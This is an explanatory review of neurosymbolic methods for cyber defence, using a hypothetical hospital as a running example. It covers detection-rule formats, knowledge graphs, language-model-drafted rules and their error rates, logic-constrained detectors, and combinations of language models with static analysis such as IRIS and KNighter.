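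MITRE's D3FEND is a companion vocabulary for defences. It connects a defence to an attack technique through the things that both act on, such as a file, a user account or a network connection. Eckhoff and colleagues list it among the frameworks that could help an agent generate responses. From D3FEND, an agent could infer that filtering network traffic is relevant to an attack that depends on an outgoing connection, but not that filtering the database's traffic would cut nurses off from allergy records.

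Sigma, whose public rules attackers can often evade, is a format for detection rules. According to Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026), in *Sigma-Hunter*, a rule specifies which logs it needs, the values to look for, any filters, and a condition that combines them. It may also carry a severity, notes on false alarms and ATT&CK identifiers. Other software translates the rule into the query language of a particular log system. A rule for the hospital's database, with the backup as an exception, could look like this:

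```
title: Records database opens a connection
logsource:
  category: network_connection
  product: windows
detection:
  selection:
    Computer: records-db
    Initiated: 'true'
  backup:
    DestinationHostname: backup-server
  condition: selection and not backup
level: high
```

The agent can infer from a match that the database opened a connection to something other than the backup machine. The word "high" is only a label the rule's author chose. A basic Sigma rule matches events one at a time, so another program has to connect this alarm with an earlier one on the portal.

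A knowledge graph can hold all this material in one place. Scaraggi and colleagues describe it as a set of triples, each made up of two entities and the named relation between them. The triple (portal, connects to, database) expresses the same fact as `connects(portal, database)`. An agent can follow links from an alarm to a technique, from the technique to a countermeasure, and from the alarm to the ward that depends on the machine. Facts with more parts are harder to fit into triples. MulVAL describes a network service by its machine, program, protocol, port and privilege, and a graph would need several triples for that one fact.

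| Format | What an agent can infer | What it only labels |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Measures against a technique, and groups known to have used it | The behaviour behind an alarm |
| D3FEND | Defences that act on the same things as an attack | Types of defence, whether or not the site has them |
| Sigma | That a logged event fits a described behaviour | Severity and related ATT&CK techniques |
| Knowledge graph | Indirect relations, by following links or applying rules | Entities and links that no rule or query uses |

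### Knowledge drafted by language models

The public collections have large gaps. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found Sigma rules for only 60 of 193 ATT&CK attack patterns. Much of the missing knowledge exists as prose in threat reports, so researchers have tried using language models to extract facts from the reports and to write detection rules.

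Automated extraction of attack techniques from written reports remains unreliable. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) tested 29 methods on 90 reports about three major attack campaigns, and checked the results against techniques that people had marked. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a method's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the true techniques that it finds). Even when they pooled the findings from all the reports on a campaign, the best F1 score was 78.6 per cent for one campaign and 54.9 per cent for another. Up to a third of the misclassifications were between techniques with similar descriptions.

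These mistakes carry over into the advice an agent would give. The best method identified only 77.1 per cent of the protective measures that the marked techniques called for. Eight of the 29 methods used a generative language model, in every case the small Llama-3.1-8B. The study is therefore a poor guide to how well the strongest current models would perform.

Smaller tests show the kinds of errors language models make. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed a table of eight techniques from the end of a report and asked a language model to recover them from the text. The model returned 11 identifiers, two of which were in the table. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) compares three language models with Sigma rules on 45 sandbox reports, which record what a suspicious program did on an isolated machine. The models produced far fewer false positives than the rules and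 recovered techniques that the rules could not. But they also identified techniques without evidence in the report, and all three missed masquerading in all 21 reports labelled with it. In masquerading, a malicious file is disguised as a legitimate one.

Detection rules are easier to check, because a program can run them. In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) carried out attacks on isolated machines and cloud services at Microsoft and recorded the logs, including harmless background activity. They then gave 16 configurations of language models the logs and a library of public threat reports, and asked each agent to write a Sigma rule and a query in Microsoft's log-search language. They calculated the query's F1 score against the known attack events. Another language model graded the Sigma rule, and security researchers reviewed a sample of its judgements.

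The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1 overall. The quality of the finished rules was worth up to 0.65, of which the model earned 0.372, or 57 per cent. It scored 0.50 for naming the right ATT&CK techniques. This score is the number of techniques on both the agent's list and the correct list, divided by the number on either, so an agent that names three techniques when three are correct scores 0.50 if two match. Stronger models have appeared since the test in March 2026 and may do better.

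A rule can also be well formed but wrong. Davaslioglu and Kompella trained a small model on public Sigma rules and tested it on 188 rules it had not seen. In one example, the correct rule required both a particular program and a particular pattern in its command. A general-purpose model kept the pattern but dropped the program. Both versions got full marks for syntax, but the one without the program would also match unrelated software.

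The trained model averaged 8.17 out of 10 overall, against 4.61 before training and 7.88 for the best general-purpose model. These figures call for caution because the prompts included hints taken from the correct rules, which an analyst starting from a threat report would not have. The best general-purpose model was also the judge, so it graded its own answers, and human experts had not yet checked the results.

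Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues try to catch errors while detection rules are being written. Their system, AutoSigma, uses public knowledge bases to fill gaps in an attack report, splits the attack into steps and finds an existing Sigma rule similar to each step. One language model adapts that rule, and a second criticises the draft until it passes. They report that AutoSigma outperforms competing systems, but they assume that the reports are authentic and the knowledge bases correct. The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first.

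Language models therefore remove much of the work of drafting but add work in checking. Davaslioglu and Kompella expect an analyst to compare each draft with the fields in the local logs, run it on past data, adjust its filters and send it for review. Running a rule on old logs takes little human effort and quickly reveals false alarms. Finding what a model left out is harder. A reviewer can reject a wrong technique from a list of 11, but has to read the report to notice six missing ones, and the model was supposed to save that reading.

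The hospital should store a model's claims separately from facts that somebody has checked. One false `connects` fact could produce dozens of false conclusions, each with a valid proof trace. If each fact is stored with its source, the traces will at least show which conclusions depend on an unchecked claim.

### Missing, stale and contradictory knowledge

Faulty knowledge can ruin an analysis even when the reasoning is correct. Sommestad and Sandström tested MulVAL on networks they had built for eight fictitious organisations. Two teams of security specialists had two days to break into the machines with publicly available tools. MulVAL predicted that an intruder could gain full control of 80 of the 199 machines. The teams gained full control of 6 of those 80 (7.5%) and 34 of the 119 that MulVAL had ruled out (29%).

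The researchers traced the 34 misses to two causes. In every case, the attackers had used a flaw that the scanner failed to report. When the researchers added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL predicted only 7 of the 34 attacks. It still missed the other 27 because a rule wrongly gave a remote intruder only an ordinary user's privileges, although these flaws gave full control. With both faults corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks.

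The 74 machines that MulVAL listed but the teams didn't compromise are harder to interpret, since failing to break in within two days doesn't prove it was impossible. The networks were also more vulnerable than usual, so the exact rates may not apply to a hospital, but the method of diagnosis does. When the agent fails to predict an incident, staff can add the missing fact and run the rules again. If the rules now produce the right conclusion, the missing fact was the problem; otherwise, staff should check the rules.

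An agent with a stale inventory may keep warning about a flaw that staff corrected last week, or overlook a machine that they installed yesterday. Such repeated warnings are one sign that the inventory is out of date, and traffic from an address it does not list is another. Dating every fact lets the agent flag those that are overdue for a check.

Contradictory rules are easy to miss because plain Datalog doesn't treat them as an error. One rule may derive `block(portal)` because of a suspicious download, while another derives `keepOpen(portal)` because patients are waiting for results. The program will list both, and the agent may switch back and forth or obey whichever it happens to process last. With defeasible rules that have no stated priority, the usual result is that neither conclusion holds, so the agent does nothing. A further rule can bring the clash to somebody's attention:

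```
conflict(M) :- block(M), keepOpen(M).
```

The agent can then ask a person before it acts, but staff still have to decide which of the two rules should win.

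## Adding rules to a detector that learns from data

The hospital's rules have so far worked on facts that the agent either has or lacks. A learned detector supplies scores instead, such as 0.9 for how closely last night's session resembles the use of a stolen account. Builders have joined rules to such scores at three points:

- the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, so that the rule affects the detector's weights
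- the inference step, where the trained detector turns its scores into a verdict
- a check on the output, which runs after the detector has raised an alarm

Suppose the rule is that certain attacks can only hit web servers. Including it in the training objective teaches the detector to give lower scores for those attacks to traffic going to any other machine. Applying it at inference lowers the score of a single suspicious connection to a machine that isn't a web server. Using it to check the detector's output discards the alarm about that connection.

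| Where the rule enters | Extra cost | What staff can change without retraining | Whether the rule always holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Longer training, nothing afterwards | Nothing | No, it is only a tendency |
| Inference step | Some reasoning for every verdict | Rules and their weights, but only if the system computes with them directly | No, strong evidence can outweigh it |
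| Output check | A lookup for every alarm | Any rule or fact in the check | Yes, for every alarm that reaches the check |

### Rules in the training objective

A Logic Tensor Network (LTN) gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. A neural network supplies the values of basic statements, such as "this session is an attack", and arithmetic replaces "and", "not" and "if". The training program can then calculate how a small change in any weight would affect a rule's truth value, and it adjusts the weights to make the rules truer overall.

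Take the rule "if a stranger is using this account, then this session is an attack". Let $a$ be the truth of the condition and $b$ the truth of the conclusion. One common formula for the truth of "if A then B" is

$$T = 1 - a + ab$$

If the detector gives $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, it has nearly recognised the stranger but has not recognised the attack. The rule's truth is 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37. The slopes show how training can raise it:

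$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial b} = a = 0.9 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial T}{\partial a} = b - 1 = -0.7$$

Raising $b$ by 0.1 increases the truth by 0.09, and lowering $a$ by 0.1 increases it by 0.07. A training step in proportion to these slopes, with a step size of 0.1, raises $b$ to 0.39 and lowers $a$ to 0.83, which raises the truth to 0.49. The hospital wanted only the change in $b$. The change in $a$ makes the detector slightly worse at recognising strangers. If the detector never recognised a stolen account, $a$ would be 0 and the rule would be completely true whatever the value of $b$. Only labelled examples of stolen accounts prevent training from moving towards that result.

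### Reasoning shortcuts

Emanuele Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when a detector satisfies the rules during training but learns the wrong meanings for the terms in them. This can happen even when every final answer is correct.

Suppose the hospital's detector learns to predict whether two statements are true of each session, "the account is stolen" and "the download is unusually large". A rule defines an incident as a session for which at least one statement is true. Staff have labelled past sessions only as incidents or non-incidents. Either statement, both or neither may be true, so there are four kinds of session. The detector must mark both statements false for the "neither" sessions, because any other combination would make them incidents. For each of the other three kinds, it can use any of the three combinations that produce an incident. There are therefore 3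 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to match every label, and only one of them gives both statements their intended meanings.

One of the 26 wrong ways swaps the two statements. Nobody would notice the swap while the agent only reports incidents. If staff later add a rule that locks stolen accounts, the agent will lock out a nurse who is exporting a month of records for an audit and leave the stolen account open.

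More incident labels of the same kind would not reveal the swap. Several other checks can:

- Staff can label a small sample of sessions for the intermediate statement itself. If these labels settle "stolen" for all four kinds of session, only 4 of the 27 ways remain, and "stolen" has the right meaning in all of them.
- The builder can train several copies from different random starting weights. If the copies agree about incidents but disagree about which accounts are stolen, the rules and labels have not settled what "stolen" means.
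- The builder can count how often a rule's condition gets a high score. A rule whose condition is almost never true may be satisfied only in the empty sense, as at $a = 0$.

It also helps to have a program calculate what it can, rather than making the detector learn it. For example, the size of a download is in the logs, so the detector doesn't need to learn to predict it.

The survey *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) suggests that explanations grounded in security concepts can expose reasoning shortcuts. This works only if someone checks the concepts independently. Without that check, the detector with swapped meanings would produce a clear but wrong explanation that the nurse's audit was a stolen account.

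### A test on web attacks

A rule has no such loophole if its condition is a known fact. Grov, Halvorsen and colleagues (2024) tested a rule of this type in *On the use of neurosymbolic AI for defending against cyber attacks*. Their detector sorted network flows, which are summaries of the traffic between two machines, into harmless traffic and two kinds of attack on websites. The attacks were brute force, which is repeated guessing of passwords, and cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker inserts malicious code into a web page.

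The data came from CICIDS2017, a public collection of simulated traffic, and included about 168,000 harmless flows and 2,159 attacks. The baseline was a small three-layer neural network. The LTN used the same network but expressed the training labels as rules, such as "every flow labelled XSS is XSS", and added a rule about the site, that a flow that doesn't involve a web server is neither a brute-force nor an XSS attack. If the neural network scores such a flow $x$ for brute force and $y$ for XSS, the same arithmetic gives the rule a truth of $(1-x)(1-y)$. Training can raise this only by lowering the attack scores, because the layout of the site's computer network determines which flows the rule covers.

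Precision for XSS rose from 0.088 to 0.213, so about 21 in every 100 XSS alarms were correct instead of 9, while recall hardly changed. For brute force, precision also rose, but recall fell from 0.686 to 0.622. Recall may have fallen because all flows share the same weights, so lowering scores for other traffic can also lower them for real attacks.

In *NeSy for defending against cyber attacks*, Eckhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network and a separate detector for each attack. They added a second rule, that traffic between two machines inside the organisation is not an attack, and trained on equal numbers of harmless and malicious flows.

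| Experiment | Attack | Precision without added rules | Precision with them | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grov and colleagues | XSS | 0.088 | 0.213 | 0.628 | 0.648 |
| Grov and colleagues | Brute force | 0.090 | 0.155 | 0.686 | 0.622 |
| Eckhoff and colleagues | XSS | 0.028 | 0.104 | 0.929 | 0.964 |
| Eckhoff and colleagues | Brute force | 0.066 | 0.154 | 0.847 | 1.000 |

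Precision improved in all four comparisons, which is decent evidence that even a basic fact about a network can help a simple detector. But none of these detectors is close to usable. In the 2024 test, the baseline flagged 8.4 per cent of harmless flows as attacks and the LTN flagged 3.7 per cent. At the hospital's million events a day, false alarms would fall from 84,000 to 37,000. Grov and colleagues deliberately simplified the test and didn't claim it was realistic. Eckhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their LTN does worse than the best existing detectors on average across all classes.

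The second rule would be dangerous in the hospital. Its staff worry most about an intruder who controls the portal and then attacks the records database, and all of that traffic is internal. If the intruder started guessing database passwords, the rule would push the detector towards treating the guesses as harmless. Testing on the benchmark could not reveal this, because the researchers wrote the rule for attacks that all came from outside.

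Eckhoff and colleagues found they could catch some bad rules by measuring, after training, how true each rule was across the training data. When they added an absurd rule, that all harmless traffic is brute force, its truth value stayed far below the others' because the labels contradicted it. An analyst can use low values to decide which rules to review. The method can't catch a rule that is wrong about the hospital but fits the data, and the rule about internal traffic had a high value.

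Neither experiment tested the simplest alternative, running the baseline unchanged and discarding every web-attack alarm about traffic that doesn't involve a web server. That filter would enforce the rule without exception, and staff could edit it at any time. The LTN might still do better, because a network that doesn't have to separate web attacks from unrelated traffic can use its weights for harder distinctions. Without this comparison, the experiments can't show how much of the gain required new training.

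### Weighted rules at inference

*KnowGraph* (Zhou, Lal and colleagues, 2024), partly funded by the ACTION Institute, applied rules after graph neural networks had produced scores. These networks work on a set of points and the links between them. In the paper's security test, the points were computers and the links were logins from one computer to another. A graph neural network describes each computer with a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring computers, so a login's score reflects the surrounding computers and logins.

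KnowGraph combined three of these networks. The main one scored each login as malicious or harmless. Another did the same job but looked only at the area within two links of the login. The last predicted whether the login used NTLM, an older and less secure Windows method of proving a user's identity. Three rules connected them:

- If a login is malicious, it uses NTLM.
- If the two-link network's verdict is malicious, so is the main network's.
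- If the two-link network's verdict is harmless, so is the main network's.

None of these is always true, so each rule $f$ has a weight $w_f$. For a set of verdicts $t$, let $f(t)$ be 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. A Markov logic network, the model behind this approach, gives the verdicts the probability

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Bigl(\sum_f w_f\, f(t)\Bigr)$$

where $Z$ makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Breaking a rule of weight $w$ divides the odds by $e^w$. Suppose the main network gives a login a probability of 0.6 of being malicious, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the login certainly did not use NTLM. If the NTLM rule has weight 1, the odds fall to 1.5 / 2.72 = 0.55, a probability of 0.36. With weight 3, the probability falls to 0.07. A higher initial score could still outweigh the rule, unlike in Datalog, where a single exception makes a rule false.

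In one passage, Zhou and colleagues reverse the NTLM rule, writing "if NTLM, then malicious". That version would raise the score of every harmless NTLM login. Their list of rules has the sensible wording, but the slip shows that even specialists can easily reverse a rule.

As with uncertain facts in probabilistic Datalog, the exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of verdicts grows, so Zhou and colleagues trained another graph network to approximate it. This makes reasoning fast enough for large networks but removes part of the usual advantage of written rules, because staff who add a rule have to retrain the reasoning network, though not the three detectors. Hakim and colleagues say analysts can modify KnowGraph's rules without retraining, but Zhou and colleagues' description contradicts this.

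#### What the results mean in daily alarms

Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. After they removed repeated links, 45 million remained, 518 of them malicious. All the methods did very well when they were trained and tested on the same graph. In a harder test, they had to judge parts of the network that were not in their training data.

On unseen parts, KnowGraph achieved an AUC of 0.9112, against 0.8973 for Euler, an earlier detector used as the baseline. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious login scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so KnowGraph would rank only one or two more pairs correctly in every hundred. But the AUC covers all possible alarm thresholds, including many that would produce more alarms than a security team could handle. The difference is much bigger in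 the detection rates at low false-positive rates.

The Los Alamos data average nearly 780,000 links a day, so the hospital's figures of a million events and 20 malicious ones make a fair illustration. If the detection rates carried over, a day would look like this:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Malicious events Euler finds | Malicious events the two-link network finds | Malicious events KnowGraph finds |
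|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

Finding seven malicious events instead of none is a real improvement, but those seven would be among about 5,000 alarms, a precision of 0.14 per cent. KnowGraph could be one source of evidence for an agent that combines several, but no hospital would have the resources to investigate everything it flags.

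#### How much came from human knowledge

Only the NTLM rule contains knowledge about security. The other two require two detectors to agree, a way of combining models that would work in any field. Adding the NTLM network and its rule to the main network raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.8973 to 0.9003. With the two-link network already present, the same addition raised it from 0.9006 to 0.9112, so the knowledge seems to have helped more in combination with that network. The comparison of the parts doesn't include a simple average of the models, so it doesn't test Zhou and colleagues' claim that their reasoning method beats one.

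They also checked the rules against the dataset, so a test on the same dataset may overstate how well the rules work. On a network where intruders used a newer login method, the NTLM rule would lower the scores of the logins that the agent needs to find.

A second test, on fraud at the online marketplace eBay, gives another reason for caution. Zhou and colleagues tried the detectors on a later period that did not overlap with the training data, and the existing method's AUC was 0.498, no better than chance. KnowGraph reached 0.609, and 0.649 when they averaged over several copies with slightly altered weights. Even the averaged version found only 4 per cent of the fraud at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent.

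The learned rule weights were hard to interpret. The rules written by eBay's experts, about new accounts and mismatched postcodes, had weights below 0.002, which change the odds by less than 0.2 per cent in the formula above. Several of the other weights were negative, which would favour breaking the rule. The approximating network makes the final decision, so the weights may show little about how it uses a rule, and reading them would not explain an alarm.

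### Checking alarms against written knowledge

Kalutharage, Liu and Chrysoulas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic learning and domain knowledge-driven explainable AI*, placed their knowledge after the detector. Their system watches the Internet of Things, meaning networked devices such as sensors and industrial tools. It handles a suspicious event in several steps:

1. A learned model flags traffic as abnormal.
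2. A method called SHAP estimates how much each feature of the traffic contributed to that result.
3. A knowledge graph, built from data and from experts' knowledge, determines whether the abnormality is really an attack. It draws on security rules that set threshold values for traffic features.
4. For a confirmed attack, the system works out from the influential features whether the attack threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. A language model then helps to match it to techniques and countermeasures in ATT&CK.

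In the hospital, the model might flag a bulk download because it involves so many requests. If the graph contains the fact that an approved audit is running from that account, the agent could dismiss the alarm. When the audit ends, staff delete that fact, and the next such download raises an alarm without any retraining.

Kalutharage and colleagues report an overall detection accuracy of 97 per cent with the domain knowledge included, but accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare. In the hospital, where 20 of a million daily events are malicious, a detector with that accuracy would make 30,000 mistakes a day, while one that never raised an alarm would be 99.998 per cent accurate. Kalutharage and colleagues also report 100 per cent accuracy for the information drawn from ATT&CK. Haque and colleagues got far worse results extracting techniques from written reports, but that is probably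 a much harder task than matching a few traffic features to known techniques.

Such a check can still raise precision a great deal, as can setting events aside before detection. If it removed 95 per cent of the hospital's 1,000 daily false alarms but also 5 per cent of the 20 true ones, precision would rise from 2 to about 28 per cent.

A check that only dismisses alarms cannot recover an attack that the detector missed. It also gives intruders a way to hide, because one who learns about the audit can download records from the same account until the audit ends. The hospital can limit this by giving every exception an end date and a maximum volume, and by having staff review a random sample of dismissed alarms each week. Builders can also use a shield, which checks the agent's actions instead of its alarms.

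Output checks can also connect alarms over time to address attacks whose individual steps look harmless. In a second experiment, Grov and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn written descriptions of past attacks into ordered sequences of ATT&CK techniques. An alarm can indicate more than one technique, so a logic program tested whether any interpretation of a whole series of alarms fitted one of these sequences. In their example, the first alarm could indicate two techniques, and only one of them let the series match a known sequence.

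The experiment showed that the method can run but did not measure how often it is right. The method fails to match a sequence if the detector misses any of its steps. A detector with a 65 per cent chance of finding each step, independently of the others, would find all four steps of an attack only about 18 per cent of the time (0.65⁴). *DeepChronos* (2026) addresses the same problem by using temporal reasoning to detect multi-step attacks.

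### Does deeper integration work better?

The three approaches differ in how closely they join learning and logic. Hakim and colleagues suggest that a closer connection often brings better results. The 2026 revision of their survey covers 103 publications. They classify 22 as deep integration, where a system trains its learned and symbolic parts together or closely interleaves them. Another 55 describe systems with separate parts that interact, and the remaining 26 are baselines that are not neurosymbolic. Two reviewers independently screened a fifth of the papers and agreed closely on which to include, so the collection is a useful overview of the field.

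The evidence for the link between depth and performance is much weaker, because the systems do different jobs and their evaluations used different measures. A table of six representative systems lists an AUC of 91.2 per cent for KnowGraph, 21.3 per cent precision for Grov and colleagues' LTN, 97 per cent accuracy for Kalutharage and colleagues' system and a 30.3 per cent completion rate for a program that tests networks for weaknesses. These figures cannot show whether performance improves with depth. Two of the six systems are also among the baselines that Hakim and colleagues classify as not neurosymbolic.

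The same table gives each system a score out of 5 for grounding (how well its outputs correspond to security concepts), instructibility (how well it responds to analysts' feedback) and alignment with the organisation's objectives. Hakim and colleagues assigned the scores from published descriptions and say they are qualitative judgements on a small sample. Greater depth doesn't consistently bring higher scores either. Kalutharage and colleagues' output check got 4.1 for grounding, compared with 4.0 for the LTN.

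The survey also reports that KnowGraph improved average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks true cases at the top of its list, more than 1,200-fold. This figure comes from the eBay test, where average precision rose from 0.0001 to 0.121. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, however, the same version of KnowGraph found 1.4 per cent of the fraud, compared with 1.0 per cent for the baseline.

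Adding rules also doesn't necessarily reduce the computation a detector needs to run. *Neurosymbolic AI for network intrusion detection systems* (Bizzarri, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists high resource use and heavy computational demands among the problems with purely data-driven detectors that motivate neurosymbolic research. However, KnowGraph needs three graph networks and a reasoning network where Euler needs one. An LTN adds computation during training but leaves the finished detector the same size. Researchers are still trying different combinations. *DeepWeave* (2026) combines neural and symbolic evidence in network detection, and *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) focuses on floods of traffic in industrial networks, where computing power may be scarce.

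To test whether depth matters, someone would have to put the same rule in each of the three places, using the same detector and dataset. Until then, the hospital should start with an output check, because staff can correct a mistake in it within minutes. If the builder later wants to move a rule into inference or training, the new version should outperform the detector with the output check.

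## Pairing language models with program analysis and planners

A program can often check a suspected flaw in the patient portal's own code by tracing the code or running it, whereas most alarms about traffic cannot be checked this way. This suggests having a language model propose where a flaw might be and a formal tool, meaning a program that follows fixed rules, check the proposal.

### What the classical tools establish

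Static analysis examines code without running it. Suppose the portal lets patients download a test result by sending the name of a file. If that name can travel from a patient's browser to the function that opens files, and nothing checks it on the way, a patient could request somebody else's file. Taint analysis is a form of static analysis that looks for such routes. It needs to know the sources, where untrusted data comes in, and the sinks, where such data could do harm. In Datalog, the method looks much like the hospital's rules for intruders:

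```
tainted(X) :- source(X).
tainted(Y) :- tainted(X), flows(X, Y), not safetyCheck(Y).
alarm(Y)   :- tainted(Y), sink(Y).
```

Fuzzing runs a program on very large numbers of generated inputs. It works best with a crash detector, which stops the program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as reading memory it has already released. Without one, the program might keep running and the error would go unnoticed.

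Static analysis can in principle cover every path through a program, including paths that almost never run, while fuzzing tests only the paths that its inputs reach (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *KNighter*). But this coverage comes with false alarms. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran the static analyser CodeQL on the gpac project and got 6,345 warnings about one class of flaw. Of these, 4,827 arose because the analyser didn't account for a project convention that certain functions, as its programmers use them, never return a null pointer.

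| Tool | What a positive result establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | The code contains a route that fits the rules | Flaws that no rule describes; whether a real input could take the route |
| Fuzzer | These inputs reach these parts of the program | Every part that no input has reached |
| Crash detector | This run broke a stated rule, for example about memory | Flaws in other runs, and flaws that break no such rule |

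If the portal showed one patient another patient's results, it would not crash, so a fuzzer with an ordinary crash detector would report nothing.

### IRIS: a model labels and an analyser traces

CodeQL comes with hand-written lists of sources and sinks for more than 360 Java library modules, but it can't find a route if either end is missing from its lists. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, used a language model to fill in the missing ends. Their system works in four steps:

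1. CodeQL lists the outside functions that a Java project calls, along with the inputs to the project's own public functions.
2. A language model labels the items on this list that are sources or sinks for one class of flaw, such as path traversal, which means reaching files outside the intended folder.
3. CodeQL traces the unchecked routes from those sources to those sinks.
4. The model reads code from each route and decides whether the alarm is real, writing its explanation before its verdict.

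In one Java library, for example, CodeQL alone missed a known flaw because its lists lacked the necessary functions. With the model's labels, it reported eight routes. The model classified five as false alarms and kept three, including the real flaw.

CodeQL checks only part of what the model proposes. It can establish that data flows from one function to another, but it will still trace routes to a harmless function that the model has wrongly labelled as a sink. The last step reverses the usual roles, with the model checking CodeQL's output.

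Li, Dutta and Naik tested IRIS on 120 Java projects, each with a known flaw of one of four types. With GPT-4, IRIS found twice as many of these flaws as CodeQL alone.

| Class of flaw | Known flaws | CodeQL alone | IRIS with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 55 | 22 | 31 |
| Operating-system command injection | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 31 | 4 | 13 |
| Code injection | 21 | 0 | 8 |
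| All | 120 | 27 | 55 |

The average share of false alarms per project fell from 90.0 to 84.8 per cent, so most of IRIS's alarms still counted as false. These figures are too high for both tools, because an alarm counted as correct only if its route passed through code that developers had changed to fix the known flaw. An alarm about a second, unknown flaw counted as false. When the researchers examined 50 of IRIS's alarms by hand, they judged that 27 showed a potential way in for an attacker. By that standard, which is weaker than a confirmed flaw, 46 per cent of the 50 would be false alarms.

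The system found 55 flaws when GPT-4 labelled both the sources and the sinks. With GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks it found 36, and with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks it found 24, fewer than CodeQL alone. A small model, DeepSeekCoder 7B, came close to GPT-4 with 52 flaws, but on average 95.4 per cent of its alarms were false. It applied labels liberally and was then poor at dismissing the alarms that resulted.

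The software flaws used in this test were public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. A second test avoided this problem by running IRIS on current versions of 30 projects. The researchers inspected the 16 projects where it raised alarms and found four previously unknown flaws that CodeQL alone had missed.

IRIS can look only for kinds of flaw that fit its prepared queries, as *QLCoder* (2025) notes. Its developers have since added seven classes of flaw, according to the project's page, *IRIS*. But *ARQ* (2026) objects that tracing untrusted data is the wrong method for many flaws in C and C++, which often involve a program using memory after releasing it. It says that most classes of flaw in those languages require reasoning about the lifetime of memory or about several pointers to the same place.

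### KNighter: a model writes reusable checkers

KNighter, which Yang and colleagues built for the Linux kernel, addresses some of these memory flaws. The kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, so paying a model to read all of it, and to read it again after every change, would be expensive. One function that requests memory appears about 7,000 times in the kernel. When the request fails, the function returns an empty pointer, and forgetting to check for this creates a flaw. KNighter uses a model to write a checker for that mistake, and the checker can then examine all 7,000 places without the model.

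The model learns each mistake from a patch, a past correction to the kernel:

1. It reads the patch and the function that the patch changed, and describes the mistake.
2. It plans how a checker could detect the mistake.
3. It writes the checker as an extension of the Clang Static Analyzer, an open-source tool, and repairs any errors that stop the checker from compiling.
4. KNighter runs the checker on the code before and after the patch. The checker passes if it reports more problems before the patch than after it, and fewer than 50 after it.
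5. A checker that passes scans the whole kernel. The model inspects a sample of five warnings and, if too many look false, revises the checker. The revised version must still pass the test in step 4.

Step 4 gives KNighter a safeguard that IRIS lacks. A plausible but wrong description of the mistake will usually produce a checker that fails this step, regardless of how the model judges the description. Of 61 patches, 39 led to a checker that passed. Of the 273 failed attempts, 173 produced checkers that flagged neither version of the code, and 34 produced checkers that flagged both.

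After revision, 37 checkers were usable. Writing them cost about $0.24 per patch. The model filtered their warnings down to 90 reports, and the researchers confirmed 61, a precision of 68 per cent. Much of that precision depended on the filter. In a separate sample of 79 raw warnings, only seven were real. The filter kept all seven and removed 50 of the 72 false ones.

Yang and colleagues found 92 new bugs in the kernel with checkers derived from a further 100 patches. Developers confirmed 77 of them and had fixed 57 when the paper appeared. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Smatch, an analyser with hand-written checks for the kernel, produced 4,840 errors and warnings on the same code but found none of the bugs that KNighter found. Its checks did not include the fact that particular kernel functions can fail.

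KNighter did much worse in an independent test. Li, Jiang and colleagues built checkers from 18 of the original patches and tried them on 110 known flaws in C and C++ projects, but the checkers found none of them. On current code, the checkers gave 48 warnings, of which 81 per cent were false. The two results are compatible because a checker finds repetitions of the mistake it came from, and 18 patches cover few mistakes. KNighter therefore has the same strength and weakness as a Sigma rule. It also struggles with flaws that span several functions, which *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) attributes to the Clang analyser. To handle such flaws, the analyser requires specifications that language models rarely get right.

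That paper's own system, MoCQ, has the model write whole CodeQL queries. The paper found that these queries and IRIS's labels complement each other. But giving the model more control doesn't always help. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that QLCoder, which also has a model write complete queries, performed worse when the model could compile and run them without restriction, because it did so too often.

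### The AI Cyber Challenge

IRIS and KNighter only issue warnings. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that would prove a flaw exists and then repair it without human help. The challenge used real open-source software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, explains that an earlier DARPA contest had used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture.

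*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies the final, held in August 2025. Systems from seven teams ran unattended for about 143 hours. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 C and Java projects, the largest with 4.9 million lines of code, and contained 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not have memorised the answers. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, or $945,000 for all seven, excluding engineers' time. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43.

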